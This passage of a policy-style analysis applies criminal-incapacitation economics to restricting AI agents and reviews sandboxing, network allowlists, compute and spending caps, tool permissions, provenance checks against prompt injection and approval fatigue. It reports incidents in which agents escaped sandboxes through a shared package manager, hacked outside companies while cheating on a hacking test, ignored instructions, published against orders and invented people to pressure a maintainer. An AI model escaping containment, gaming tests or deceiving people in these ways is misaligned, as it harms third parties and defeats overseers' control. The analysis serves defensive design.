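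Suppose an agent commits a harmful act in one task out of a thousand, so q = 0.001, and each such act causes $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100 per task, and a restriction that blocks 90 percent of harmful acts avoids $90 of it. If the restriction's cost, u + k, is $30 per task, its net benefit is $60 per task. Over 10,000 tasks, the restriction would cost $300,000 and prevent nine of the ten expected harmful acts, avoiding $900,000 of harm.

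The chance q has no counterpart in Shavell's condition, because his undeterred offender is certain to commit another crime if free. In this example, an agent's harmful acts are rare, so the operator restricts it on 999 harmless tasks for every harmful one. A restriction on an agent therefore has to cost little per task, even when a single harmful act would cost a great deal.

A restriction can meet the condition and still be the wrong choice. Suppose a stricter version blocks 99 percent of harmful acts and costs $50 per task. It avoids $99 of harm per task, so it easily meets the condition, but its net benefit is $49, compared with $60 for the version that blocks 90 percent. The stricter version avoids only $9 more harm per task and costs $20 more. An operator should therefore compare the cost of each added restriction with the harm it would prevent beyond what cheaper ones already prevent.

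A restriction may also be worth its cost to society but not to the operator. The retailer pays the $30, but most of the harm falls on other people. If the authorities trace one harmful act in twenty and make the retailer pay for all the harm that act caused, the restriction saves the retailer only 0.05 × $90 = $4.50 per task. The retailer would not adopt it voluntarily, although society would gain $60 per task. With these figures, the retailer has a reason to restrict the agent only if it expects to pay for at least a third of the harm.

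The condition leaves out harm that moves to a less restricted system when work shifts there, the counterpart of Ehrlich's new car thieves. It also assumes the forbidden acts have no value to anyone, whereas Shavell would subtract the gain b from h.

### When the harm is uncertain

Nobody is likely to know h to within a few percent. If the true figure could be ten times lower or higher than $100,000, the answer is different at $10,000.

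| Harm per act | Harm avoided per task | Net benefit after a cost of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9 | −$21 |
| $100,000 | $90 | $60 |
| $1,000,000 | $900 | $870 |

The restriction breaks even when h, the harm per act, is about $33,000. Restricting the agent loses $21 per task if h is $10,000, but failing to restrict it loses $870 per task if h is $1,000,000. If h could take only these two values, restriction would be worthwhile on average once the probability of the higher value exceeded about 2.4 percent.

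This reasoning favours caution, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who wants to justify a restriction can always imagine a harm large enough to outweigh the drawbacks. The estimate of how likely that harm is therefore needs as much evidence as the estimate of its size.

The operator can calculate how much better information is worth. Suppose the three figures in the table are equally likely. Without knowing which is correct, the operator should restrict every task, for an average net benefit of $303. An operator who knew the true harm could drop the restriction when h was $10,000, which would raise the average to $310. Knowing the true harm is therefore worth paying up to $7 per task.

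The condition multiplies q by h, so the same proportional error in either has the same effect. If both estimates were ten times too high, the restriction would avoid $0.90 per task, and if both were ten times too low, it would avoid $9,000. Test results may be a poor guide to q in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's runs, for example, were cyber-security evaluations and provide little evidence about an agent that answers a shop's mail. The figure for r has to come from tests of the restriction itself.

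### Restricting only the risky tasks

An operator can keep its agents more useful by restricting only the tasks or agents that seem most likely to cause harm. The retailer might let its agent answer customers freely but limit any task that involves paying a new recipient. Criminologists call the human version selective incapacitation, reserving long prison sentences for the offenders thought most dangerous.

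The savings depend on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose a screening program flags 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks, and eight of the ten harmful acts would occur in those tasks. Restricting only the flagged tasks costs $30,000 and, at r = 0.9, avoids $720,000 of harm. The net benefit is $690,000, compared with $600,000 for restricting every task.

If the program caught only five of the ten, the net benefit would fall to $420,000, and the operator would do better to restrict everything. With these figures, the two policies are equally good if the program catches seven, and selective restriction is better only if it catches more. Even if it caught eight, a screening cost of more than $9 per task would make restricting everything the better policy.

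Greater harm makes selective restriction less attractive. When each harmful act does $1,000,000 of damage, restricting every task brings a net benefit of $8.7 million, while restricting only the flagged tasks brings about $7.2 million. The harm from the two harmful tasks that the program misses outweighs the usefulness it saves.

Polinsky and Shavell note that repeat offenders are more likely to be worth incapacitating because they are more likely to offend again. An operator could similarly place tighter limits on a model that had behaved badly in repeated tests, though those limits would also apply to copies that had never done anything wrong.

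### The objection from preventive justice

Selective restriction resembles restraining people because of what they are expected to do, a practice many lawyers find troubling. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the logic of incapacitation could justify imprisoning someone who had committed no crime, if the state could predict danger accurately. They add that a past harmful act may in practice be the best basis for a prediction. But in their theory the act matters only as evidence of future danger, so innocence alone would not rule out imprisonment.

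The legal scholars Beyleveld and Brownsword argue in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* that innocence should protect people from preventive restraint as it protects them from punishment. They compare John Doe, whom a court convicts of a crime he did not commit, with Richard Roe, whom the state restrains although he would never have offended. Roe may suffer less public disgrace, but in both cases the state makes an adverse moral judgment and abandons the presumption of innocence. In Roe's case it may do so merely because he fits a profile.

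Beyleveld and Brownsword conclude that the state should restrain a person only if the evidence shows beyond all reasonable doubt that he would otherwise commit a serious crime. The restraint should be no greater than necessary, and the person should be able to demand reasons and challenge them. They accept that this standard may reduce overall utility.

A difficulty is that nobody can check whether Roe would have offended, because the restraint removed the opportunity. Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that courts cannot directly know the truth about Doe either. In both cases officials have only evidence, and they may later find that it was wrong.

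They also don't think the state can avoid the objection by calling restraint risk management. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a majority of the US Supreme Court treated detention before trial as regulation, not punishment. Justice Marshall, dissenting, imagined Congress finding that unemployed people were responsible for much violent crime and placing all of them under a night-time curfew. He argued that the majority's reasoning would count this as regulation too.

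Almost no restriction on an agent would meet the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the screening example, 992 of the 1,000 flagged tasks are harmless. With h at $100,000, restriction is worthwhile even if only one task in 3,000 would cause harm. But the standard exists to protect people, and nobody is accused when a payment account is limited. Beyleveld and Brownsword base their argument on Alan Gewirth's moral theory, which concerns the conditions human beings need to pursue their own plans. It is far from clear that the theory covers an agent working on its operator's task.

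Operators, however, are people or organisations made up of people. Suppose a company that hosts agents imposes tight limits on all customers from one country because earlier customers there caused more trouble. An honest retailer in that country would lose business because of a prediction about people like him, and the objection would fully apply. Beyleveld and Brownsword reject a lower standard of proof for measures against a whole class. The company could avoid the problem by setting the same limits for every agent that does the same kind of task, though it would lose some of the savings from selection.

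Many restrictions on agents resemble what Beyleveld and Brownsword call technological management, meaning designs that remove a practical option instead of threatening a penalty. Their examples include supermarket trolleys that lock when taken out of bounds and concrete barriers that keep vehicles off the pavement. They want a community to authorise such measures only where they fit its moral principles. One of their concerns comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines citizens who almost never do wrong because their laws steer them without their noticing, but who cannot explain why their conduct is good.

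That concern hardly applies to a payment account, but restricting agents has a related drawback. If an agent cannot buy fake reviews, its operator has no evidence of whether it would have bought them, and so may keep the limit long after it has stopped being useful. A developer can recover some of this evidence by running the same model in a simulation without the limit.

### Whether the agent's own loss counts

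Shavell includes the offender's welfare in the social cost. He subtracts the offender's gain b from the harm h and adds the offender's suffering d to the cost of prison. In his example, imprisoning an offender for two periods costs 50 and has a benefit of 90. If the state ignored the offender's gain and suffering, the cost would be 10 and the benefit 100. If h were only 40, imprisonment would not be worthwhile when the offender's welfare is counted, because it would cost 50 and have a benefit of 30. It would be worthwhile if the offender's welfare were ignored, because the cost would fall to 10 and the benefit would rise to 40.

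Counting the offender's gain oddly implies that the people who most want to commit the crime, and so are the hardest to deter, are also the least worth restraining. Shavell classes people as undeterrable when their gain, b, exceeds 2d, which is 40 in the example. Imprisoning someone with a gain of 45 would still be worthwhile, since the net harm of 55 exceeds the cost of 50. Imprisoning someone with a gain of 55 would not, since the net harm would be only 45.

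Miceli considers a version that leaves out the offender's gains and suffering, reasoning that violent crimes are unlikely to have any social value. In this version, if the harm from an offender exceeds the cost of prison, the best sentence is as long as the law allows. Otherwise, a limited sentence may still be worthwhile as a deterrent.

Both models concern human beings, who can plainly suffer in prison. It is uncertain whether restriction harms an AI agent at all. An agent's failure to finish a legitimate task is a loss to the operator, so u already includes it, and counting it as a loss to the agent too would be double counting. A separate term is justified only if the restriction makes the agent itself worse off, in a way that matters apart from anyone's use of it.

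If we call that loss a, the condition becomes r·q·h > u + k + a. In the main example, a would have to exceed $60 per task to change the answer. Someone who saw a 1 percent chance that restriction harms the agent, and valued that harm at $500 per task, would set a at $5 and still restrict the agent. The term would matter more if r·q·h were close to u + k, or if a severe restriction on many agents prevented very little harm.

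## Isolating the agent and limiting its network, compute and spending

Isolating an agent can bring r, the share of harmful acts that a restriction blocks, close to 1, because isolation works even when nobody recognises an act as harmful. But this holds only while the boundary around the agent is closed. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents had reached other organisations' systems from environments that were supposed to be sealed.

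### Isolating the machine

A language model only produces text. When it writes a command, a separate program runs the command on a computer, and isolating the agent starts with choosing that computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions the model requests, such as editing a presentation.

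The lightest form of isolation is a container, in which the operating system shows the agent's programs only certain files and processes. The retailer's agent could delete every file in its container without touching the shop's accounts on the same computer. But all containers on a machine share the core of one operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose everything the containers were meant to separate.

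A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs it and gives it a share of the real machine's processor and memory. An agent that takes over the simulated operating system still has to get past the hypervisor to reach anything else. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for hypervisors that isolate malicious AI systems, argues that training alone is not enough and that developers also need to sandbox a model while it runs. A model may fake compliance during training, and some prompt can bring out any harmful behaviour that training has not ruled out.

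Separate hardware gives the agent a physical machine to itself, which rules out harm that depends on sharing a processor or memory with someone else. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that in OpenAI's tests of its own containment, some agents escaped from virtual machines and others communicated through a shared processor. But separate hardware is wasteful, because nobody else can use the machine when the agent is idle.

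Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware protect the computer and its other users, but not the people an agent can reach over a network. The retailer's agent could run in a very secure virtual machine and still buy fake reviews if that machine had a browser and a payment account.

### Limiting the network

A network that blocks outbound traffic by default lets programs connect only to approved destinations, whereas many networks let them connect to anything that is not on a list of known dangers. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default as part of a security programme it began in April 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

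While a complete network block holds, the agent cannot attack outside systems, publish anything, send out data or buy anything online. It can still do damage inside the sandbox or put something harmful into the work it hands back, such as faulty code that a person later installs elsewhere.

Most agents need some connections, so the operator adds an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. The retailer might list the shop's website, its mailbox and its payment provider. The agent then couldn't visit a review seller's website, but it could still write to the seller, because a mailbox can reach anyone with an e-mail address. An allowlist makes contact with unlisted destinations impossible only if no listed service passes anything on to them.

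The operator can also keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox, in a small relay program that adds the right key to each permitted request. The agent can use a service without seeing the key, so it can't copy the key, use it from another machine or keep using it after the task ends. It can still misuse the service during the task. The relay also protects only the operator's keys. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on the public internet.

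### Why every permitted service widens the agent's reach

If a sandbox's allowlist contains only one machine, but that machine can connect to the internet, the agent can potentially reach anything that machine can reach. Whether it does depends on how well the machine resists misuse, and its designers may never have expected a capable attacker inside the company.

A shared service can also connect agents in separate sandboxes. If two agents can both write to the service and read from it, each can leave information there for the other. A thousand agents that an operator meant to keep separate may then be able to cooperate.

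The risk grows with the number of services. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of containing a flaw the agent can use, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 6 percent with three services and 18 percent with ten. For the most capable models, 2 percent is probably much too low. OpenAI limited its research environment to the connections it needed for metrics, logging and authentication, but its testing agents still found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

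In the Hugging Face incident, the permitted service was a package manager, an internal server from which agents could install software. The sandboxes had no internet access, but the package manager did, because it had to download the software. By OpenAI's account, an agent first used it to leave a message for other agents on 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet through it on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response when the server failed in early July did not recognize its significance. They had rebuilt the server by 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day.

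The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and many were looking for ways to cheat. On 9 July one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing platform. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster.

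A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate and begin shutting down the test runs. The isolation had not stopped the agents, which by then had had unauthorised internet access for almost eight weeks, with at least one interruption. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

### Connections that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber-security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems from an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. One is the Claude Mythos 5 case described earlier. In all three, the environment's connection to outside systems was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

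In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. The four cases involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the package registry's security system removed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the company was real, but this didn't make it stop. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

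The research model's decision to stop provides little reassurance, because it usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same task. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic itself discovered the January case only in August.

### What the two failures imply for reliability

Nobody had closed Anthropic's boundary, but OpenAI's was closed and the agents breached it. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws, which checking the settings would not have revealed. The reliability of a closed boundary therefore depends on the agent as well as the sandbox, and it falls as agents get better at finding flaws. A value of r measured with last year's model may be too high for this year's.

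A model needs no such skill to use an open connection. In Anthropic's cases, r was zero from the start for every model that used the environment. An open connection is also much easier to fix, because a short script can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run and cancel the run if it succeeds. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents are evidence of poor checking and of how the models behave once they are online, but not evidence that the models would have escaped a properly closed sandbox.

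Some incidents fall between the two. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found and used a configuration error to get limited internet access from an environment that was meant to be offline.

Configuration errors can matter more than the strength of the sandbox. Suppose a closed sandbox blocks 99 percent of harmful acts, but there is a 5 percent chance that someone has left it open. The true value of r is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so about six percent of harmful acts get through instead of one. With the same chance of being left open, even a perfect sandbox would let through five percent. The operator should therefore check the sandbox's connections before paying for stronger virtual machines.

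Both companies had also switched off safeguards that customers' versions of the models have, because they wanted to measure what the models could do and were relying on isolation to contain them. This left little else to keep the agents off the internet when the isolation failed. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT.

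Several layers are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each fail once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if one person configures all three and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake that opens them all, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

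### From a single layer to offline environments

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. By default, cyber evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox should connect only to the model, the access keys should stay outside it, and partners should verify this setup before every evaluation. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

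The rules also require partners to tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second sentence may be false, and a model that reads it and then finds a working connection has reason to conclude that the systems it can see are simulated. An instruction not to use the internet still makes sense if the connection is open, though it relies on the model to obey.

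In October Anthropic went further, restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the decision followed incidents outside cyber-security testing. In one, after a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, the model exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In another, a model submitted an online form after being told to stop before that step. In a third, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information, which ended up as spam. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of the incidents arose in the company's internal use of Claude.

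Anthropic described the effects as minimal, but the incidents still matter for the choice of restriction. Many of these models were doing ordinary work, and their internet access was intentional, so checking for open connections would not have helped. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and says it will keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

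OpenAI first separated its systems more thoroughly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes controls designed so that breaking into one task or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. The company also removed some shared services that might be vulnerable. These changes address the weakness in the July incident, where a single package manager connected many sandboxes to each other and to the internet.

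On 23 October OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was training its most advanced models without live internet access. The announcement came three weeks after training resumed under the new policy. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

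OpenAI gives the models a stored and indexed copy of web pages, which it calls an "offline world", instead of the live web. The models can still use browsers and code environments and learn to search there, but without reaching any real website. They can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, these limits have to hold even when an agent keeps trying to get around them.

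An agent working in an offline copy of the web can't submit a form to a real website or attack one through the browser unless it first breaks out of the environment, so the copy is only as secure as the isolation around it. Offline copies also suit developers better than most operators. A model can learn to fill in forms on a stored page, but the retailer's agent has to answer new messages from customers, which a stored copy doesn't contain.

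OpenAI has said it will allow broader access when its safeguards justify it, without specifying what would be sufficient. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still describes sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research. It presents them as one part of a defence that also includes alignment training, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions.

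### What disconnection costs

OpenAI has not completely disconnected its research environment and says that doing so is not feasible. Some monitoring and testing processes need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* and Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Isolating an agent therefore conflicts with monitoring it. People outside the sandbox can monitor the agent only if information leaves the sandbox, and the services that carry the information give the agent something to attack.

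A company could avoid the conflict by putting the monitoring staff inside as well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued before the October decision that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his view and cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who was tired of being told simply to unplug the models. The engineer said that training requires access to many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

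OpenAI's policy is less disruptive than the arrangement Adler described because it cuts off only the agents, not the whole data centre. Staff can still work remotely, and the company says its models don't need the live internet for training or most evaluations. However, some connections remain, and somebody has to defend them indefinitely.

OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the change, but gave no total. Right after the July incident, it paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. In August, a significant amount of work on its Astra models was still waiting to move to the new environments. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring. After the incidents, it paused its external cyber evaluations,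 and its riskier training environments were out of use for several weeks.

Isolation may also make tests less informative. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argues that evaluators have to get as close as possible to the threat they are testing for, which may require controlled internet access (Insurance Journal, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). His company sells such tests and ran the environment in Anthropic's incidents, so he has an interest in the matter, but the concern is reasonable. If a model looks harmless only because its test environment was too limited, a developer may release it with too few safeguards, which could do more harm than the isolation prevented.

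### Limits on time, copies and money

A cap on computing time ends a task after a set number of hours or amount of processing. It makes a harmful act impossible only if the act needs more computation than the cap allows and the agent cannot get more elsewhere. Some harmful acts take so little time that no practical limit would prevent them. An agent with a payment account, for example, could buy fake reviews in minutes.

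Time limits are more useful against agents that persist with a hopeless task. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents mainly responsible had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, and some tried riskier approaches as they used more. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared messages. A lower limit would have ended many of these attempts sooner, but it would also have stopped some slow, legitimate solutions. An eight-hour limit would have cut short all seven of Anthropic's runs, although some of the damage might already have happened by then.

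The limit has to cover the whole group if agents can share their work. Fifty agents with four hours each have 200 hours in total, and if each leaves notes for the next, the group can finish a task that no single agent had time for. The agents in July pooled their work and computing power across runs that were supposed to be separate. They also ran code on other companies' servers, where OpenAI's limits did not apply. A cap on computing time therefore depends on network limits to keep agents from getting more elsewhere.

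Limiting the number of copies of an agent reduces the number of attempts to escape. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. With ten independent copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. With 700, roughly the number of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, it is about 50 percent. If the copies can communicate, one copy's success may be enough to let all of them out. Running fewer copies reduces the risk of escape but doesn't eliminate it, and it also reduces the amount of useful work the agents do.

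A spending cap works best when it limits total spending as well as each day's spending or each payment. Suppose a batch of fake reviews costs $300 and a retailer's agent may spend $50 a day. The cap blocks a single $300 payment, but if the seller accepts instalments, it only delays the purchase by a few days. A $200 limit for the whole task would make the purchase impossible at that price. The limit should apply to the retailer's account rather than to each agent, because twenty agents with $50 a day each can spend $1,000 a day.

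An agent with no money can still do harm if it can use free services. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published its package with the help of a free e-mail service. A spending cap limits what the operator can lose from the account, but the harm to other people can be much larger than what the agent spends.

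## Setting tool permissions and approvals

An agent that pays a shop's invoices cannot work in a sealed sandbox, because it has to reach the shop's mailbox, accounts and bank. Its operator can still limit what it may do in each. The guiding rule, called least privilege, is to give an agent only the access its current task needs.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. Permissions set limits, while approvals are a form of supervision and work only if the person approving pays attention.

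### The procedure, worked for invoices

The operator lists the task's steps, then gives the agent the narrowest access it needs for each one. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 500 supplier invoices a month.

| Step | Access granted | Access withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Collect invoices | Read one mailbox folder | Other folders, sending or deleting mail |
| Match each invoice to an order and a delivery | Read orders and delivery records | Creating or changing either |
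| Find the supplier's bank account | Read the supplier register | Adding suppliers, changing bank details |
| Prepare the payment | Create a draft for a registered supplier | Typing in a payee |
| Release the payment | Release matched drafts up to $2,000 | Releasing larger ones without approval |
| Record the payment | Add an entry to the accounts | Changing or deleting earlier entries |

Most of these steps need only read access. An agent that can only read the supplier register might misread it, but it can't add a false supplier. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to its live systems. An intermediate setting in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets the agent create and edit files but not delete them.

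The operator should separate reversible write actions from irreversible ones. A draft payment harms nobody until someone releases it, but a bank may be unable to recall a transfer. Irreversible actions may be a small part of an agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool uses by the company's customers' agents and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified the tool uses itself. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, so the share could be much higher in finance.

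Access should also expire, so that a leaked credential is useful to a thief for hours instead of years. The invoice agent might receive a new credential each morning that stops working once it has finished the day's invoices. Claude Cowork does something similar by giving each session its own token with reduced powers, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own access.

Any action that is still dangerous requires approval. If 25 of the 500 invoices exceed $2,000, the retailer has 25 payments to approve or reject each month. The payment system has to hold each one until the retailer approves it from an account the agent cannot use. Each approval should cover one payment of a stated amount to a stated supplier, so that the agent can't reuse the approval for another payment.

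### Which frauds the permissions prevent

Some frauds now fail even if they deceive the agent. A fraudster who invoices the shop from an invented company gets nothing, because the payment system pays only registered suppliers. An e-mail claiming that a real supplier has changed banks fails because the agent cannot edit the register. A duplicate invoice fails if the system closes each order once the shop has paid for it, and an inflated invoice fails if the system refuses to pay more than the order was worth. The payment system has to make these checks itself, because a deceived agent can report that an invoice matches an order when it doesn't.

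Other frauds would still work. The fraudster can instead send the e-mail about the new bank account to the retailer, who can edit the register. A supplier can charge for goods it never delivered if a warehouse worker signs for them. A supplier can also avoid the retailer's attention by persuading the shop to split a $5,000 order into three smaller ones, each under the $2,000 limit. The retailer could apply the limit to each supplier's monthly total instead, but many more honest invoices would then need approval.

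The permissions also limit the losses they don't prevent. Suppose the account holds $400,000 and the shop's unpaid orders come to $60,000. An unrestricted agent could send the whole $400,000 to a stranger, while the restricted agent could pay out at most $60,000, and only to the shop's existing suppliers.

### Why an instruction is not a restriction

The retailer could save some work by leaving the account open and instructing the agent to pay only registered suppliers, and this would probably prevent many bad payments. Ozer and Nti, for example, eliminated cheating from 280 episodes by adding one sentence to the instructions. But an instruction is not incapacitation, because the agent can still make a forbidden payment. A language model reads the instruction as text, along with the invoices, web pages and other instructions it encounters, so the instruction only makes such a payment less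 likely.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that disobeyed an instruction about where to post its results. The company was testing the internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The model instead followed the contest's rules, which told entrants to post to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a flaw in the sandbox and published its result.

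OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of record-breaking entries later cited the method. Removing the post was easy but could not undo the effects of publishing it. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

The case is evidence against both the sandbox and the instruction, since both failed. But the sandbox had stopped earlier models, which gave up on posting to GitHub, and it delayed this one for an hour. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, a particular problem for an agent that works for days. Further training improved this, but a payment limit does not depend on the agent's memory.

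A user can also unknowingly give an agent an attacker's instructions. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude was doing what its user had apparently asked, so a safeguard in the model had no unusual behaviour to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's files and connections would have helped.

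In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the agents had broad internet access and no instruction limiting how they used it. They needed the internet to download tools for a hacking exercise, but their connection also let them open accounts, publish code and write to strangers, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

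In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July the Institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour. The Institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

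The agents' internet access went well beyond what they needed to download tools. If they had only been able to download from a few listed sites, they would have had no direct way to write to the maintainer. The incident is not evidence that these agents ignore instructions to stay off the live internet or avoid deceiving people, because nobody had given them such instructions.

### Checking where data came from

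Fixed permissions cannot prevent every misuse of a tool that the agent needs. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a shirt again. While looking for a verification code in the user's e-mail, the agent reads an advertisement containing a planted instruction to buy a different product, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent has permission to buy things, and an order for the second product looks as ordinary as an order for the shirt. The only sign of a problem is that the product came from an advertisement instead of the user's order history.

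*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that tracks where data comes from. The model writes a short program from the user's request before it reads any outside material. Separate software then runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source, and checks the labels against rules before it lets a tool use the data.

The invoice agent's program might read the invoice, extract the order number and amount, look up the supplier's account and pay. A request for an extra payment in the invoice can't add a step, because the program is already written. The invoice could still contain a false account number. The software would label that number as coming from an e-mail, and a rule that accepts account numbers only from the register would block the payment.

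Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. Two other studies found much larger drops in task completion on the same benchmark. *SPA* (2026) tested a system that, like CaMeL, plans before it reads. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a rule about where data came from with a stricter one that also tracks how trustworthy and confidential the data is.

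| Design | Tasks completed without the data rule | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| *SPA* | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement*, rule about origin | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement*, stricter rule | 83.7% | 33.2% |

The systems and their starting points differ, so only the drop within each row is informative. In *SPA*, the data rule stopped about half of all attempts before they ran, usually because the plan would have passed untrusted data to a sensitive tool. An invoice agent would have the same problem. The amount due always comes from an outsider's document, so a rule against using any untrusted data in a payment would block every invoice. The retailer would need an exception, such as accepting the amount if it is no higher than the order's value.

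The gain in security can also be small when other protections already work. Without its data rule, *SPA* let only four attacks succeed, and with the rule it let none of 949 succeed. Preventing those four attacks lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points, but all four were in the banking tasks, where a single successful attack could be expensive. The comparison also changes under attack. When the data contained planted instructions, the completion rate in *Formal Policy Enforcement* fell to 72.5 percent for the agent that had only AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The agent that also followed the rule about origin completed 63.8 percent of its tasks.

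Summers and colleagues reduce the loss by telling the agent why the software blocked a call and which data it may use instead, so the agent can correct the call and continue. They report that across four benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent, while task completion rose by up to 12.7 percent. These results are the most encouraging, but they relied on rules written for each task. A language model drafted most of them from examples the researchers had prepared. That effort is easier to justify for an agent that pays 500 similar invoices a month than for one that gets a new kind of request every hour.

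### How people respond to approval requests

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is a failure only if people don't notice the few that aren't.

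Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid software testers. During each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. If these figures applied to other work, r, the share of harmful acts that human approval blocks, would be only about 0.14.

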